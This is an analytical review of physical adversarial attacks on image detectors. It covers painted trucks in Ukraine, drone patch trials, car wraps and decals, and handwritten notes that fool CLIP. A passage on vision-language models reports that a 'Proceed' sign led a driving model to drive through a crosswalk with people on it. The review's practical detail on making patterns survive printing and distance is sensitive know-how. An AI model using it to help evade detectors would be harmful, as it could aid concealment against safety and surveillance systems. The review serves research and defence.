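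The claim about simpler alternatives has some experimental support, but mostly from sound recordings. A speaker-recognition program identified 82% of voices correctly. Nearly inaudible computed noise lowered this to 70%, ordinary static to 56%, and a reduced sampling rate to 32%. The comparison favours the simpler methods, because the researchers had computed the noise to fool a different kind of program, one that transcribes speech. They also simulated small metal reflectors on vehicles in radar images. These cut a detector's mean average precision from 57% to 32%, but retraining restored it to 56%, so retraining can counter simple attacks as well as computed ones.

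The best-known argument that the threat to camera-based recognition is overstated comes from *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), which points out that anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing signs anyway. The argument is weaker when an attacker needs the sign to look normal for weeks, because a bag is much more obvious to passers-by than a sticker.

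### A Jeep in the desert

Five members of the RAND team describe the drone test more fully in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). They used four versions of Faster R-CNN. One had been trained only on everyday photographs and scored zero on overhead images even without an attack. The other three had further training on satellite, aircraft or low-altitude drone images.

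The researchers first pasted their patches into stored images. As controls, they also pasted in patches of random pixels of the same size. The table gives mean AP, then recall, for patches of 320 by 320 pixels.

| Further training | No patch | Random patch | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 5% / 12% | 3% / 7% | 2% / 3% |
| Aircraft images | 45% / 62% | 27% / 38% | 0% / 1% |
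| Low-drone images | 71% / 77% | 71% / 76% | 2% / 73% |

On the low-drone images, the computed patch cut average precision (AP) to 2% but hardly affected recall. The detector still placed a box on most of the vehicles, but it also added many false ones. Recall was measured using up to 100 boxes per image, so a strict confidence threshold could still have removed the correct box. Even so, the fall in AP does not mean that the patch hid the vehicles, since the team had computed it to maximise the detector's whole training loss.

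For the physical test, a drone followed a Jeep Wrangler around a desert property in California, mostly from 400 feet, and recorded 22 videos. The team fixed printed patches four feet square to the roof and laid others on the ground along the route. They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. Close-up phone photographs of the patches did produce false detections, so the printing was not the cause of the failure.

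The team suspects that scale was the problem. Each pixel in the satellite images covers 30 centimetres, so a patch 160 pixels wide represents 48 metres on the ground. The printed patch was 1.2 metres wide, one-fortieth of that. In one digital check, resizing the patch or the image to 89.5% of its original size removed the effect entirely. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) is meant to handle such changes in scale, but the team used it for only one patch, with sizes from half to double, and saw no improvement. The mismatch in the desert was probably far outside that range.

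The RAND report's account of the same experiment is slightly more favourable to the attacker. At about 100 feet, the patches made the detector split the Jeep into two objects, but this effect disappeared higher up. The accounts may differ because the patches were not meant to make the detector split a vehicle.

Hartnett and colleagues suspect that much greater resources would not help an attacker, but they call this conjecture and do not claim that no physical attack could work from the air. The test is good evidence that a patch made without regard to viewing distance fails from a drone, but it provides little evidence about a pattern that covers a whole vehicle and is computed for the right distance. Altitude alone is not decisive either, since a longer lens puts more pixels on both the vehicle and its pattern. The sceptics' case depends on a detector being able to recognise a vehicle with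 fewer pixels than the pattern needs to work, which neither publication measured.

### Open weights and easier break-ins

Zhang and colleagues advised the department to keep its model weights and training data secret, but users of published detectors cannot do this. Smith and Ingram (2025), of the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, write in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that developers widely use pre-trained models, often from public repositories. Hartnett and colleagues expected many real overhead systems to rely on pre-trained models with modest further training. Further training changes the published weights, but the evidence on how much protection this gives is mixed. Red did almost as well on CIFAR-10 without knowing the model, while most of Chen's printed signs failed against most other detectors.

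Smith and Ingram still side with the sceptics. They cite the RAND report for the view that academic attacks often ignore operational conditions and may fail in practice, and they argue that an attacker with access to the computer system can often do more by tampering with it directly. In early 2024, for example, investigators found more than 100 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that contained malicious code. The argument about tampering does not apply to an attacker who can reach only the road sign. Not all academics agree with the sceptics, either. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, call the weakness "a huge risk" for automated driving.

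### What the sceptics predict

If the sceptics are right, a printed pattern should lose most of its effect outside the distances it was computed for, even where the detector still recognises the unaltered object. It should rarely work on a model the attacker has not studied, and a system that combines many frames should detect most of what a single frame misses. A computed pattern should work little better than a plain covering of the same size. Comiter's account implies none of this. If patterns are as cheap, effective and easy to share as Comiter believes, attackers should start using them outside the laboratory, whereas the sceptics would expect vandals and armies to keep to bags, nets and paint.

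## The case that ordinary paint is enough

Armies that use ordinary paint instead of computed patterns may lose nothing by it. On this view, a recognition model fails when an object no longer looks like the photographs the model was trained on, and anyone can cause that with paint. Proponents agree with sceptics that few attackers will bother to compute a pattern, but argue that this doesn't make recognition safe from them.

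### What a real attacker is free to do

Justin Gilmer and four colleagues at Google Brain and Princeton supplied much of the reasoning in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, although their target was research on defences. More than fifty papers on defences gave the attacker a randomly chosen image and a strict limit on how far to change it. Gilmer's group looked for a real product whose attacker would have to keep the change imperceptible, and found no convincing case. A subtle change may last longer before someone notices it, but an attacker who can't manage one can make a bigger change or start from a different object. The limits on real attackers are usually looser:

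| What the attacker must preserve | Example from Gilmer and colleagues |
|---|---|
| The content of a given picture or film | Someone streams a boxing match illegally and crops or re-films it to escape a copyright filter |
| An appearance that arouses no suspicion | A banned visitor wears a disguise that the guards accept |
| A payload | A spammer designs an image from scratch that still carries the advertisement |
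| Nothing | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

A supply truck has to drive and carry its load, but it can be any colour if nobody is looking for it by eye. If people are looking too, the attacker has a reason to fool both them and the model. Gilmer and colleagues apply this reasoning to Sharif's printed spectacle frames. They argue that an impostor at a guarded door would do better with a good prosthetic mask, which might also fool the guard.

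In a "test set attack", the attacker changes nothing and hopes for an ordinary error. If a model misses a fraction *e* of objects and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one miss in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 4% and 20 attempts, the chance is 56%. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog, found such errors without any apparent expertise. The photographs that fooled it included a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

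Gilmer's group then tested a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to recognise handwritten digits even when every pixel changed by up to 0.3. The network failed on every digit when they altered only the background, with no limit on the size of the change. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also worked well. They didn't need to know the weights, the design or the training data, and the median number of tries before an error was six. This is good evidence that crude changes can defeat a model hardened against subtle ones. But the experimenters saw the network's answer after each try, unlike someone who paints a truck to escape an enemy's drone.

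Ian Goodfellow, one of the five co-authors, disagreed with the others on how much ordinary errors matter. He argued that for security it also matters whether an attacker can easily find and repeat an error, and whether many models share it. A computed attack is predictable in this sense, while an attacker who applies an untested coat of paint may cause an error but can't rely on it.

### How unfamiliar paint lowers a score

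Distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is given in use. Suppose that nearly every truck in a detector's training photographs is dark green. The detector learns to rely partly on colour, because dark green helps to distinguish the trucks from their surroundings. A truck painted in other colours lacks that cue. Bold stripes may also break up the edges that the detector uses to find the truck's outline.

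In the invented example below, a detector adds up the evidence from three features, subtracts 3, and converts the total *s* to a confidence score with the formula 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ).

| | Dark green | Orange | Striped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxy outline | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Dark green panels | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheels and windscreen | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Total minus 3 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Confidence | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

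At a threshold of 0.25, the detector still finds the orange truck but misses the striped one. A real network combines far more features than anyone can list, so the painter can't work out these numbers beforehand. The stripes might leave the score unchanged or even raise it.

An optimised attack removes much of this uncertainty, but it requires access to the model or a surrogate. Ordinary paint requires neither. Its effect isn't guaranteed, but because it isn't fitted to one model's weights, the same new coat may weaken several detectors if they learned from similar photographs of green trucks. The effect lasts only while the paint is unfamiliar, and a developer can add photographs of striped trucks to the training set.

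There is some evidence that many models rely on surface appearance. DT Next's *Vision gap*, an article by researchers in visual perception, explains that image models often use texture or simple pixel patterns where people use shape. In a study published in September 2026, Biyu He of New York University and her colleagues tested more than 200 networks on distorted images. According to Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, the networks consistently did worse than people when only the overall shape was left. ntv's *KI scheitert oft an simplen Silhouetten* (2026) gives the example of a cat, which people reliably recognise from a rough silhouette. The finding makes it plausible that one change of surface could cause errors in many models, but it doesn't show that paint does so, because a painted truck keeps its windows, wheels and shadow, which a silhouette lacks.

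Some clothing experiments are evidence against the idea that ordinary paint is enough. In Wang's simulations, computed patterns usually hid the figures from YOLOv5, but random camouflage rarely did. Clothes may be an unfair test, though, because a general-purpose detector is trained on people wearing all sorts of colours, so another odd shirt is hardly unfamiliar. Odd colours may be less familiar to a detector trained on military trucks, since nearly all of those trucks may have been green.

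### Zebra stripes on the supply roads

In late May 2026, pro-Russian bloggers began to report trucks painted in black and white stripes, according to *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a France 24 article reprinted by Modern Ghana. One photograph, shared on Telegram on 31 May, shows a Kamaz truck. TWZ's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* identified Kamaz and Ural trucks and two patterns, one of roughly straight stripes and the other of leaf-like swirls. Both patterns covered most of the truck's exterior, including the wheels and tyres. TWZ regards the paint as improvised, and nothing in the reports suggests that anyone optimised it against a recognition model.

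Ukraine was then attacking Russian supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front, partly with the American-made Hornet drone. According to RFE/RL, the drone's software may flag an object, the operator selects it, and the drone steers itself to the target. Paint could therefore interfere either when the software searches for trucks or when it follows one the operator has chosen. TWZ presumes that the Russians mainly want to avoid detection during the search.

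Two specialists told RFE/RL that the tactic might work. Geert De Cubber, who studies autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, said that a detector learns to associate colours, patterns and textures with each label. He said that green paint and the "Z" that marks Russian vehicles would be obvious cues, and that a pattern missing from the training images would certainly affect the detector's performance. He added that military developers deliberately keep their detectors narrow so that a system trained on military buses does not give school buses the same label. This narrowness may make a detector more vulnerable to new paint. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said that the stripes push a truck "out of distribution", but that any one design would work only briefly before developers retrained the model. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in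 Ukraine* (2026), a July note from his laboratory, calls the weakness "brittleness" and notes that human operators still fly the drones.

Brave1, a Ukrainian government-backed defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL that the Russians were always testing new camouflage and that Ukraine was always adapting. Its spokesman declined to give specifics and said that a human authorises every strike. This reply is consistent with the paint having worked for a few weeks or never having worked, and Ukraine has good reason not to disclose which.

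Others doubt that the paint has any effect. One of the Russian bloggers thought it unlikely to affect modern algorithms. UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* reports that Ukrainian analysts dismissed the stripes because the original dazzle camouflage served a different purpose. Norman Wilkinson, a British artist, devised dazzle in 1917 to keep submarine crews from easily judging a ship's range, speed and course. It worked on large ships at long distances, and the analysts argue that machine vision relies on quite different principles.

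That argument is not as strong as it sounds, since stripes can also upset a machine's estimate of distance. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes repeated black and white stripes that cause errors in systems that estimate depth. A pair of cameras, for example, measures depth by finding the same point in both pictures and comparing its position. The distance is

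*Z* = *f* · *B* / *d*

where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* the gap between the cameras and *d* the shift of the point between the two pictures. With *f* = 1,000, *B* = 0.2 metres and *d* = 20, the object is 10 metres away. If stripes repeat every 10 pixels, the program may match one stripe with its neighbour and find a shift of 10 or 30 instead, which puts the object at 20 metres or 6.7. This is an error of distance, not of recognition, and it matters only to a system that measures depth in this way.

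The type of camera matters too. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, told France 24 that Ukrainian drones reportedly carry both ordinary and thermal cameras, and that stripes would offer very little protection if the drone relied mainly on heat. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, said the paint might reduce the heat a truck gives off.

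Russia had tried something similar with aircraft. Around August 2023, old tyres appeared on the wings of its bombers, and TWZ suggested they were meant to confuse missiles and drones that identify targets by matching them to stored images. In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to identify a plane. TWZ treats her remark as confirmation. It supports the idea that simple additions can disrupt recognition, but Moore gave no failure rate and named no attack that the tyres had prevented.

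Newer disguises followed the stripes. By August 2026, Russian forces had begun to paint trucks orange instead of blue. TSN's *Росіяни почали фарбувати військові вантажівки в інший колір* quotes Petro Andriushchenko, who heads a centre that studies the occupation, as saying that this could be an attempt to confuse drones, a seasonal change or a shortage of blue paint. OBOZ.UA's *Россияне начали красить военные машины в другой цвет* adds that road-repair vehicles often use both colours, so the aim may be to pass for civilian traffic. Orange paint would work differently from the stripes, by making the truck look like a familiar object of the wrong kind, and could deceive a person as well as a model. Kikar HaShabbat's *כדור דיסקו נייד* reported a van covered in mirrors. In November, UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026) described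 roadside decoys in uniform, with mock machine guns, and said there was no reliable data on their effectiveness.

None of these reports gives a detection rate for striped or orange trucks, so the paint's effectiveness is also unproven. The spread of the stripes shows only that some Russian units thought they were worth using. Strike counts wouldn't settle the matter either, unless we knew how many trucks of each colour used the same roads. A useful test would film one truck before and after repainting, from the same heights and in the same light, and run the same detector on both films.

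### Make-up and handwriting

The artist Adam Harvey applied the dazzle idea to faces in 2010. His project, CV Dazzle, used hairstyles and bold make-up to keep the Viola–Jones face detector from finding a face. That detector compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles, such as the dark band of the eyes and the lighter cheeks below, and Harvey's designs disrupted these contrasts. He didn't need a gradient but had to know how the detector worked, so the project falls somewhere between an optimised attack and a guess. Modern face detectors are usually deep networks that don't depend on the same comparisons, so his success against Viola–Jones is little evidence that such designs would work against them.

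Handwriting requires even less preparation. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) examines CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images together with text. CLIP converts a picture and each possible label into lists of numbers, then chooses the label whose list points in the direction closest to the picture's. Writing in the picture can shift its list towards that of the written word. When the word "iPod" was overlaid eight times on a photograph of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. The Decoder reports that a single handwritten note was enough to make CLIP label an apple as an iPod. The choice of labels partly explains these errors, because CLIP makes fewer of them when the available labels describe the note as well as the object.

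These failures show that an attacker doesn't need to compute anything, but distribution shift doesn't explain them well. CLIP had learned to read, and a label misleads it because the word is familiar. A classifier that has never learned to connect written words with objects shouldn't be misled by their meaning.

Newer models still have the weakness. *SCAM* (2025) tested 99 models on 1,162 photographs of objects with misleading handwritten notes, and on the same photographs with the writing removed. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of misleading stickers and household robots, accuracy fell by an average of 26% across those models. The writing probably caused the fall, since the photographs were otherwise the same. Words added by computer worked about as well as handwritten ones. Systems that combine an image model with a larger language model were less susceptible, so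 the average doesn't describe the largest systems.

Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, tried written commands on models that control vehicles. A sign that read "Proceed" led the driving model DriveLM to choose to drive through a crosswalk with people on it, according to Ismail (2026) in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*. The sign failed in black on neon green but succeeded in yellow on a darker green, so someone who can't test several versions might pick one that fails. The team used simulations and a miniature car, and Ismail doesn't consider the attack a present danger to cars on the road. Researchers are also still working on a remedy. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), for example, proposes a way to suppress the parts of CLIP that respond to writing.

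### Retraining and the human eye

The strongest objection to relying on paint is that the defender can learn from it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the defender has a large advantage when the attacker moves first. Any procedure that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed range of images, and the defender can collect some of them and train the detector on them. Once the detector has trained on enough striped trucks, the stripes are no longer unfamiliar. They may even make the trucks easier to detect, since almost nothing else on a battlefield looks like them. TWZ suggests that a drone could hunt specifically for the pattern.

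The painters can respond with a new design, and the swirls that followed the first stripes may be an example. Humphreys expects the cycle to repeat, with each round requiring thousands of new images. TWZ notes that developers can also train on simulated images, which would shorten the wait, but that programmers could still spend a lot of time on patterns that soon disappear. According to Marijan, a model retrained too heavily on one pattern may also start to flag a logo on a civilian van or a print on a building.

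None of this helps a truck that a person can see. Stripes make it far more conspicuous than green paint does, and TWZ considers them useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to be watching, in person or through a drone's camera. Ukrainian analysts at Defence Express, quoted in Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, expect the stripes to have little effect, except perhaps a psychological one, on an operator who already has the truck in view.

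## How much of the effect is left on full-size objects

No report on the painted trucks includes footage of the same truck before and after repainting. Di and colleagues did compare their Peugeot with and without a computed pattern. YOLOv5 missed the car more often with the pattern, but the increase was less than half as large as in simulation. Sceptics would expect such a loss. Whether they are right about physical attacks in general depends on what causes the loss and whether a better-prepared attacker could avoid it.

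### What gets lost on the way to the camera

The printer alters the colours. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours for *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026). Half of the colours differed from those in the file by more than 14.4 on a standard scale where people can just notice a difference of about 1, and the printed colours were on average 46% less vivid.

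An attacker who first measures which colours a printer produces can design the decal around them. The group computed two decals for vehicle roofs with the same settings but different palettes. One could use idealised colours, and the other only colours that the printer had produced. They tested both in simulation, on segmentation models and detectors. The printable decal was reliably stronger against three of six segmentation models with a fixed list of labels, and reliably weaker against two of four detectors. Restricting the colours therefore doesn't always weaken an attack, but the choice of colours matters. Three random palettes, with as many colours as the printer's and similar lightness and vividness, gave success rates of 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6% against the same model.

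Fine detail disappears in the camera. If a square decal has *R* elements along each side and is *s* metres wide, and each pixel covers *g* metres of the scene, the number of elements across the width of one pixel is

*ρ* = *R* · *g* / *s*

For a 2.0-metre decal with 256 elements a side, seen at 5.6 centimetres per pixel, this gives 256 × 0.056 / 2.0 = 7.2. Each pixel therefore records the average colour of a block about seven elements square, or roughly 50 in all. If neighbouring elements alternate between black and white, the camera records grey. The whole decal is only 36 pixels wide, so about 1,300 pixels represent its 65,536 elements. Stripes remain visible only if each is at least about one pixel wide, which here means 5.6 centimetres.

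The attacker needs a larger decal or a pattern made of larger blocks, because a sharper file only puts more elements into each camera pixel. Shrestha and colleagues blur the pattern at every step of the optimisation so that it can't depend on detail the camera won't record. Their virtual camera covers 5.6 centimetres per pixel from a height of about 40 metres. A dashboard camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels covers one centimetre per pixel at a distance of 10 metres and would show the same decal 200 pixels wide. The limit therefore matters most for drones, satellites and distant vehicles. But many detectors shrink a picture before they process it, and the limit then depends on the area each pixel covers after shrinking. The detector in Woo and Lee (2026), *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, for example, works on images of only 256 by 256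 pixels.

The effect of lighting is harder to calculate. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh printed a patch designed to fool the YOLOv3 detector and put it in an indoor scene with a bottle, a cup, a tennis racket and other objects. They fixed the camera's exposure and turned up the lamp. Once parts of the picture became too bright for the camera to record, the detector did as well as it had without the patch. A patch pasted digitally into the captured image kept its effect at every brightness they tried.

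They then changed the colour of the lamp, and the printed patch failed under light ranging from blue to violet. To reproduce this digitally, they trained a small neural network to find the colour adjustment that best matched the real lamp, but the match wasn't close enough. In one pair of pictures, the detector's AP, averaged over the kinds of object, was 0.40 with the printed patch and 0.14 with the digital one, so the simulation made the attack look much stronger than it was. These were paper prints in one small room, and outdoor light varies in other ways. The experiment mainly shows that an attacker can simulate the lighting wrongly even with the real scene to compare against.

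On a car, reflections can also cover the pattern with white. Di and colleagues chose a matt film to reduce them, but no film covers the windows, wheels and headlights. They suggest that these parts led the detector to report a related vehicle, such as a truck or a bus, instead of nothing in some of their photographs.

### A Peugeot in printed film

The Peugeot's pattern came from an earlier project, which had computed it against YOLOv3 on a 3D model of a different car. To transfer it, Di and colleagues matched bonnet to bonnet and door to door, scaled and rotated each piece separately, and blended the seams. The pattern was also sized for a 1:24 scale model, so they enlarged it with a neural network that fills in plausible detail. The added detail makes the picture look sharp but isn't designed to fool a detector.

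They parked the car facing north, south, east and west in turn, and photographed it while walking round it at two distances and from a rooftop about two storeys up. The 394 photographs include the car in its original paint and in the wrap. The table shows the share of photographs in which each detector missed the car.

| Detector | Original paint | Computed wrap | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
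| YOLOv5 | 3.87% | 17.00% | +13.13 |
| YOLOv8 | 4.66% | 10.50% | +5.84 |
| YOLO11 | 4.39% | 7.35% | +2.96 |
| RT-DETR | 0.00% | 2.50% | +2.50 |
| SSD | 14.10% | 12.70% | −1.40 |
| Faster R-CNN | 13.60% | 10.40% | −3.20 |

If the photographs are split about evenly between the two finishes, YOLOv5 missed the car in roughly 26 more photographs after the wrap. YOLO11 missed it in about six more and Faster R-CNN in about six fewer. Chance can easily produce a difference of six in 200, especially since a detector tends to get the same result on photographs taken from neighbouring spots. The test is good evidence of an effect on YOLOv5 and weaker evidence of one on YOLOv8. For the other four detectors, it doesn't clearly show that the wrap changed the miss rate.

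The simulated results were far more dramatic. Each cell below gives the miss rate in original paint, then with the computed pattern.

| Detector | Simulation | Scale model | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.78% → 59.50% | 31.56% → 19.84% | 3.87% → 17.00% |
| YOLOv8 | 29.20% → 63.20% | 39.66% → 47.29% | 4.66% → 10.50% |
| RT-DETR | 13.09% → 63.27% | 32.78% → 62.78% | 0.00% → 2.50% |

Di and colleagues report that the effect shrank by about 60% from simulation to a real car, but that figure is for YOLOv5, the detector on which the pattern held up best. By the same calculation, the effect shrank by 83% on YOLOv8 and by 95% on RT-DETR.

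Some of the shrinkage may come from harder views in the simulation rather than from printing or weather. YOLOv5 missed 29% of the simulated cars even in original paint, and when a detector's confidence is already low for many cars, a small change can make it miss them. Dividing the extra misses by the number of cars detected in original paint is one way to allow for this. By that measure, the pattern removed 43% of YOLOv5's detections in simulation and 14% outdoors, and 58% and 2.5% of RT-DETR's. The gap is still large, so harder views explain only part of the shrinkage.

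In the scale-model tests, the pattern oddly made YOLOv5 miss the car less often, although the share of its reported boxes that were correct fell from 97% to 45%. RT-DETR's miss rate nearly doubled, but almost all its reported boxes were still correct. Di and colleagues describe the scale-model results as between simulation and reality, which fits YOLOv8 and RT-DETR but not YOLOv5's miss rate. All three detectors also missed the unaltered model in about a third or more of the photographs. A scale model is evidently a poor substitute for a real car, which also casts doubt on the scale-model tests of gradient calibration and R-PGA.

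### Evening light and a view from above

Di and colleagues took another 200 photographs of the wrapped car between late afternoon and twilight. YOLOv5 now missed it in 7.6% of them, Faster R-CNN in 0.5% and SSD in none. They think this is because a camera records less of the pattern in dim light, so the detectors rely more on the car's outline, wheels and windows. That may be true, but it can't be the whole explanation, because SSD had missed the car in its original paint 14.1% of the time in daylight. If the evening light had only cancelled the pattern, SSD's miss rate should have returned to about that level instead of falling to zero. The evening photographs were probably easier for some other reason, such as distance or angle, and there were no evening photographs of the unwrapped car for comparison.

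The 26 drone photographs, however, suggest that the pattern works well from above, where the camera captures mostly the covered roof. YOLOv5 labelled the car a snowboard, Faster R-CNN a bottle, and two other detectors a mobile phone. Di and colleagues conclude that the detectors' weakness to the pattern from above is fundamental and not specific to one design.

But they give no failure rate. All their detectors were trained on COCO's everyday photographs, few of which show cars from above. The RAND team's detector, when it had only this kind of training, scored zero on overhead images even without an attack. Some of the Peugeot's strange labels might therefore have appeared with the original paint too. To check this, the test needs photographs of the unwrapped car from the same height.

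The experiment's other weaknesses could have made the measured effect too small or too large. A pattern computed for this car and the detectors under test would probably have done better, so 13 points is not an upper limit. The week between the two sets of photographs could have raised or lowered the result. The team also never wrapped the car in an ordinary pattern, so YOLOv5's extra misses include any that a loud, unfamiliar film would have caused regardless of how it was designed. The computed design itself could account for much less than 13 points.

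### Decals against plain squares

Shrestha and colleagues made the missing comparison, though in simulation. They rendered a city from above and put a 2.0-metre decal on three vehicles not used in the optimisation, a box truck and two pickups. They had full access to one segmentation model, SegFormer-B0, and one detector, RetinaNet, and tested the same decals on other models. The size-matched control was the ordinary cargo marking they had developed the attack from. They counted only vehicles that a model found without any decal, and the next table gives the share of those that each detector then missed.

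| Detector | Ordinary marking | Computed, printable colours | Computed, idealised colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 3.4% | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 1.1% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| FCOS | 4.9% | 5.3% | 6.8% |
| YOLOv8n | 3.7% | 4.1% | 6.3% |

Computing the pattern added between 0.4 and 2.6 percentage points to the success rate of an ordinary marking. On FCOS, the attack succeeded 5.3% of the time and an ordinary marking 4.9%, so without the control a reader would have credited the attack with the full 5.3%. Shrestha and colleagues attribute at least half of the detectors' raw losses to the presence of a decal alone. Their figures support this for three of the four detectors, but for Faster R-CNN the share is closer to a third.

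The computed pattern had more effect against segmentation models. SegFormer-B0 lost 12.7% of the vehicles with the printable decal and 0.1% with the ordinary marking. The difference was largest for DeepLabv3, which lost 76.8% with the decal and 17.3% with the ordinary marking, but that model had found only 27% of the vehicles in the first place.

With a plain grey square of the same size, SegFormer-B0 lost 8.2% of the vehicles, so the printable decal's advantage was 4.5 points over plain grey, compared with 12.6 over the ordinary marking. The difference may arise because a cargo marking helps the model. The model often failed to outline the box truck's large blank roof fully. Almost any object on the roof improved the outline, and the ordinary marking improved it more than the grey square did. Someone who wants to hide a truck would choose the grey square over the marking, so grey is the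 fairer control for the claim that ordinary paint is enough.

### One picture or every picture

To find out why their decals were much weaker than the patches pictured in many papers, the same group chose 24 views of the two pickups from almost directly above and computed a new decal for each. They compared these with decals designed to work on every vehicle from every height. The last column gives the share of the vehicle's pixels that SegFormer-B0 stopped recognising outside the decal.

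| Decal | Vehicles lost | Vehicle pixels lost beyond the decal |
|---|---|---|
| One for all views, printable | 41.7% | 3.0% |
| One for all views, any pixel values | 58.3% | 6.5% |
| A new one for each view, printable | 100% | 26.2% |
| A new one for each view, any pixel values | 100% | 47.0% |

A decal made for a single picture kept the model from recognizing much of the vehicle around it, while a decal made to work in every picture hid little more than the area it covered. Both decals were the same size and used the same mathematics for the attack. Most of the difference comes from requiring one pattern to work in every picture, although the single-picture decals also didn't have to withstand simulated printing.

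Nobody can change how a truck's roof looks for each frame of a drone video, so the results for single images are an upper bound on the effect and don't by themselves show a threat. The same caution applies to the results for vehicles that Fang's group repainted digitally.

For SegFormer-B0, the decal's effect fell with height as much as the sampling limit would suggest. Seen from nearly straight above, the printable decal made the model lose 69.1% of the vehicles from below 30 metres, 18.2% from 30 to 40 metres, 6.7% from 40 to 50 metres and 3.6% from higher up. Losses with the control stayed close to zero at every height. RetinaNet showed no such trend, because the computed decal's effect barely differed from that of the ordinary marking at any height.

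### Twenty-one failures

Shrestha and colleagues also printed the decal, but they tested it on two die-cast model vehicles. A small model close to the camera can fill as many pixels as a real truck far away, because an object of length *L* at distance *d* spans *f* · *L* / *d* pixels, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. They took 24 pairs of photographs, one with the decal and one without, and 21 of the pairs corresponded to heights in the simulated range. In those 21 pairs, RetinaNet found the vehicle in every photograph with the decal.

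Zero successes in 21 attempts doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% level, is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 13.3%

In simulation, the decal worked 12.1% of the time when viewed from directly above, which is just inside that limit. If the printed decal had worked equally well, it would still have failed 21 times in a row about 7% of the time. The group therefore claims only that it did not detect an effect.

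Even the 13.3% upper limit may be too low, because the formula treats the 21 pairs as independent, but they came from only seven camera positions. If each position counts as one attempt, the limit rises to about 35%. In the one success, the detector's score fell from 0.570 to 0.356, but the photograph was taken too close to belong to the simulated range. The test also provides little evidence about the effects of paint, glare and haze on a real truck, and the group warns readers not to use its limit as a result for full-size vehicles outdoors.

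### Real cars from a balcony

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports the best outdoor result for the attacker, from tests in Adelaide. The researchers laid printed sheets of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roofs of real cars. They also tried placing three strips, each 3.2 metres long, on the ground around a parked car. They filmed one scene from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and another from a drone at 60 metres. They had full access to the detector, a version of YOLOv3 trained further on overhead photographs of cars.

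The researchers measured the average fall in the detector's objectness score. They also pasted computed and random patterns into stored images. The random patterns serve as a control for the digital results, but not for the results with printed patterns.

| Scene and position | Random pattern, digital | Computed pattern, digital | Computed pattern, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, on the roof | 29% | 71% | 66% to 80% |
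| Side street, around the car | 22% | 81% | 25% and 57% |
| Car park, on the roof | 51% | 88% | 25% to 79% |

On the side street, the roof patches were almost as effective printed as they were digitally. They worked in sun and in shade, and the detector's score still fell by 66% and 71% when the cars were moving. The strips lost much more of their effect when printed, and the effect of the roof patches in the car park varied widely from car to car. The results show that printed patterns can work on real vehicles seen from above.

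Du and colleagues gave their patches an easier task than a universal decal has, because each pattern only had to work in one place and from one distance. They computed the side-street patches from 780 photographs of that street, taken from the same height, and the car-park patches from 500 photographs of that car park. The RAND team's patches failed over the desert at a size far from the one they were computed for. Someone hiding a car from a fixed surveillance camera might know the model and the camera's position, and could then avoid that mistake. This is harder to do against a drone that may arrive from anywhere.

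A detector can still find a car after a large fall in the average score. For example, a score of 0.90 that falls by 70% is 0.27, which is still above a threshold of 0.25. The average can also come from a mixture of frames in which the patch fails and frames in which it completely hides the car from the detector.

Shrestha and colleagues cite Woo and Lee as independent evidence that patches lose much of their effect outdoors. But Woo and Lee's physical results match those from Adelaide down to the scores and the number of frames, so both sets come from one outdoor trial. Woo and Lee add digital tests that report AP as well as scores. Without a patch, the detector's AP was 56.2%. A random pattern on the roof lowered it to 20.0%, and an optimised one to 6.0%. The random pattern alone therefore produced 36 of the 50 points lost with the optimised one. Woo and Lee's conclusion that the optimised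 pattern causes most of the damage is right for the objectness score, which fell by 29% with the random pattern and 73% with the optimised one, but wrong for AP with the roof patch.

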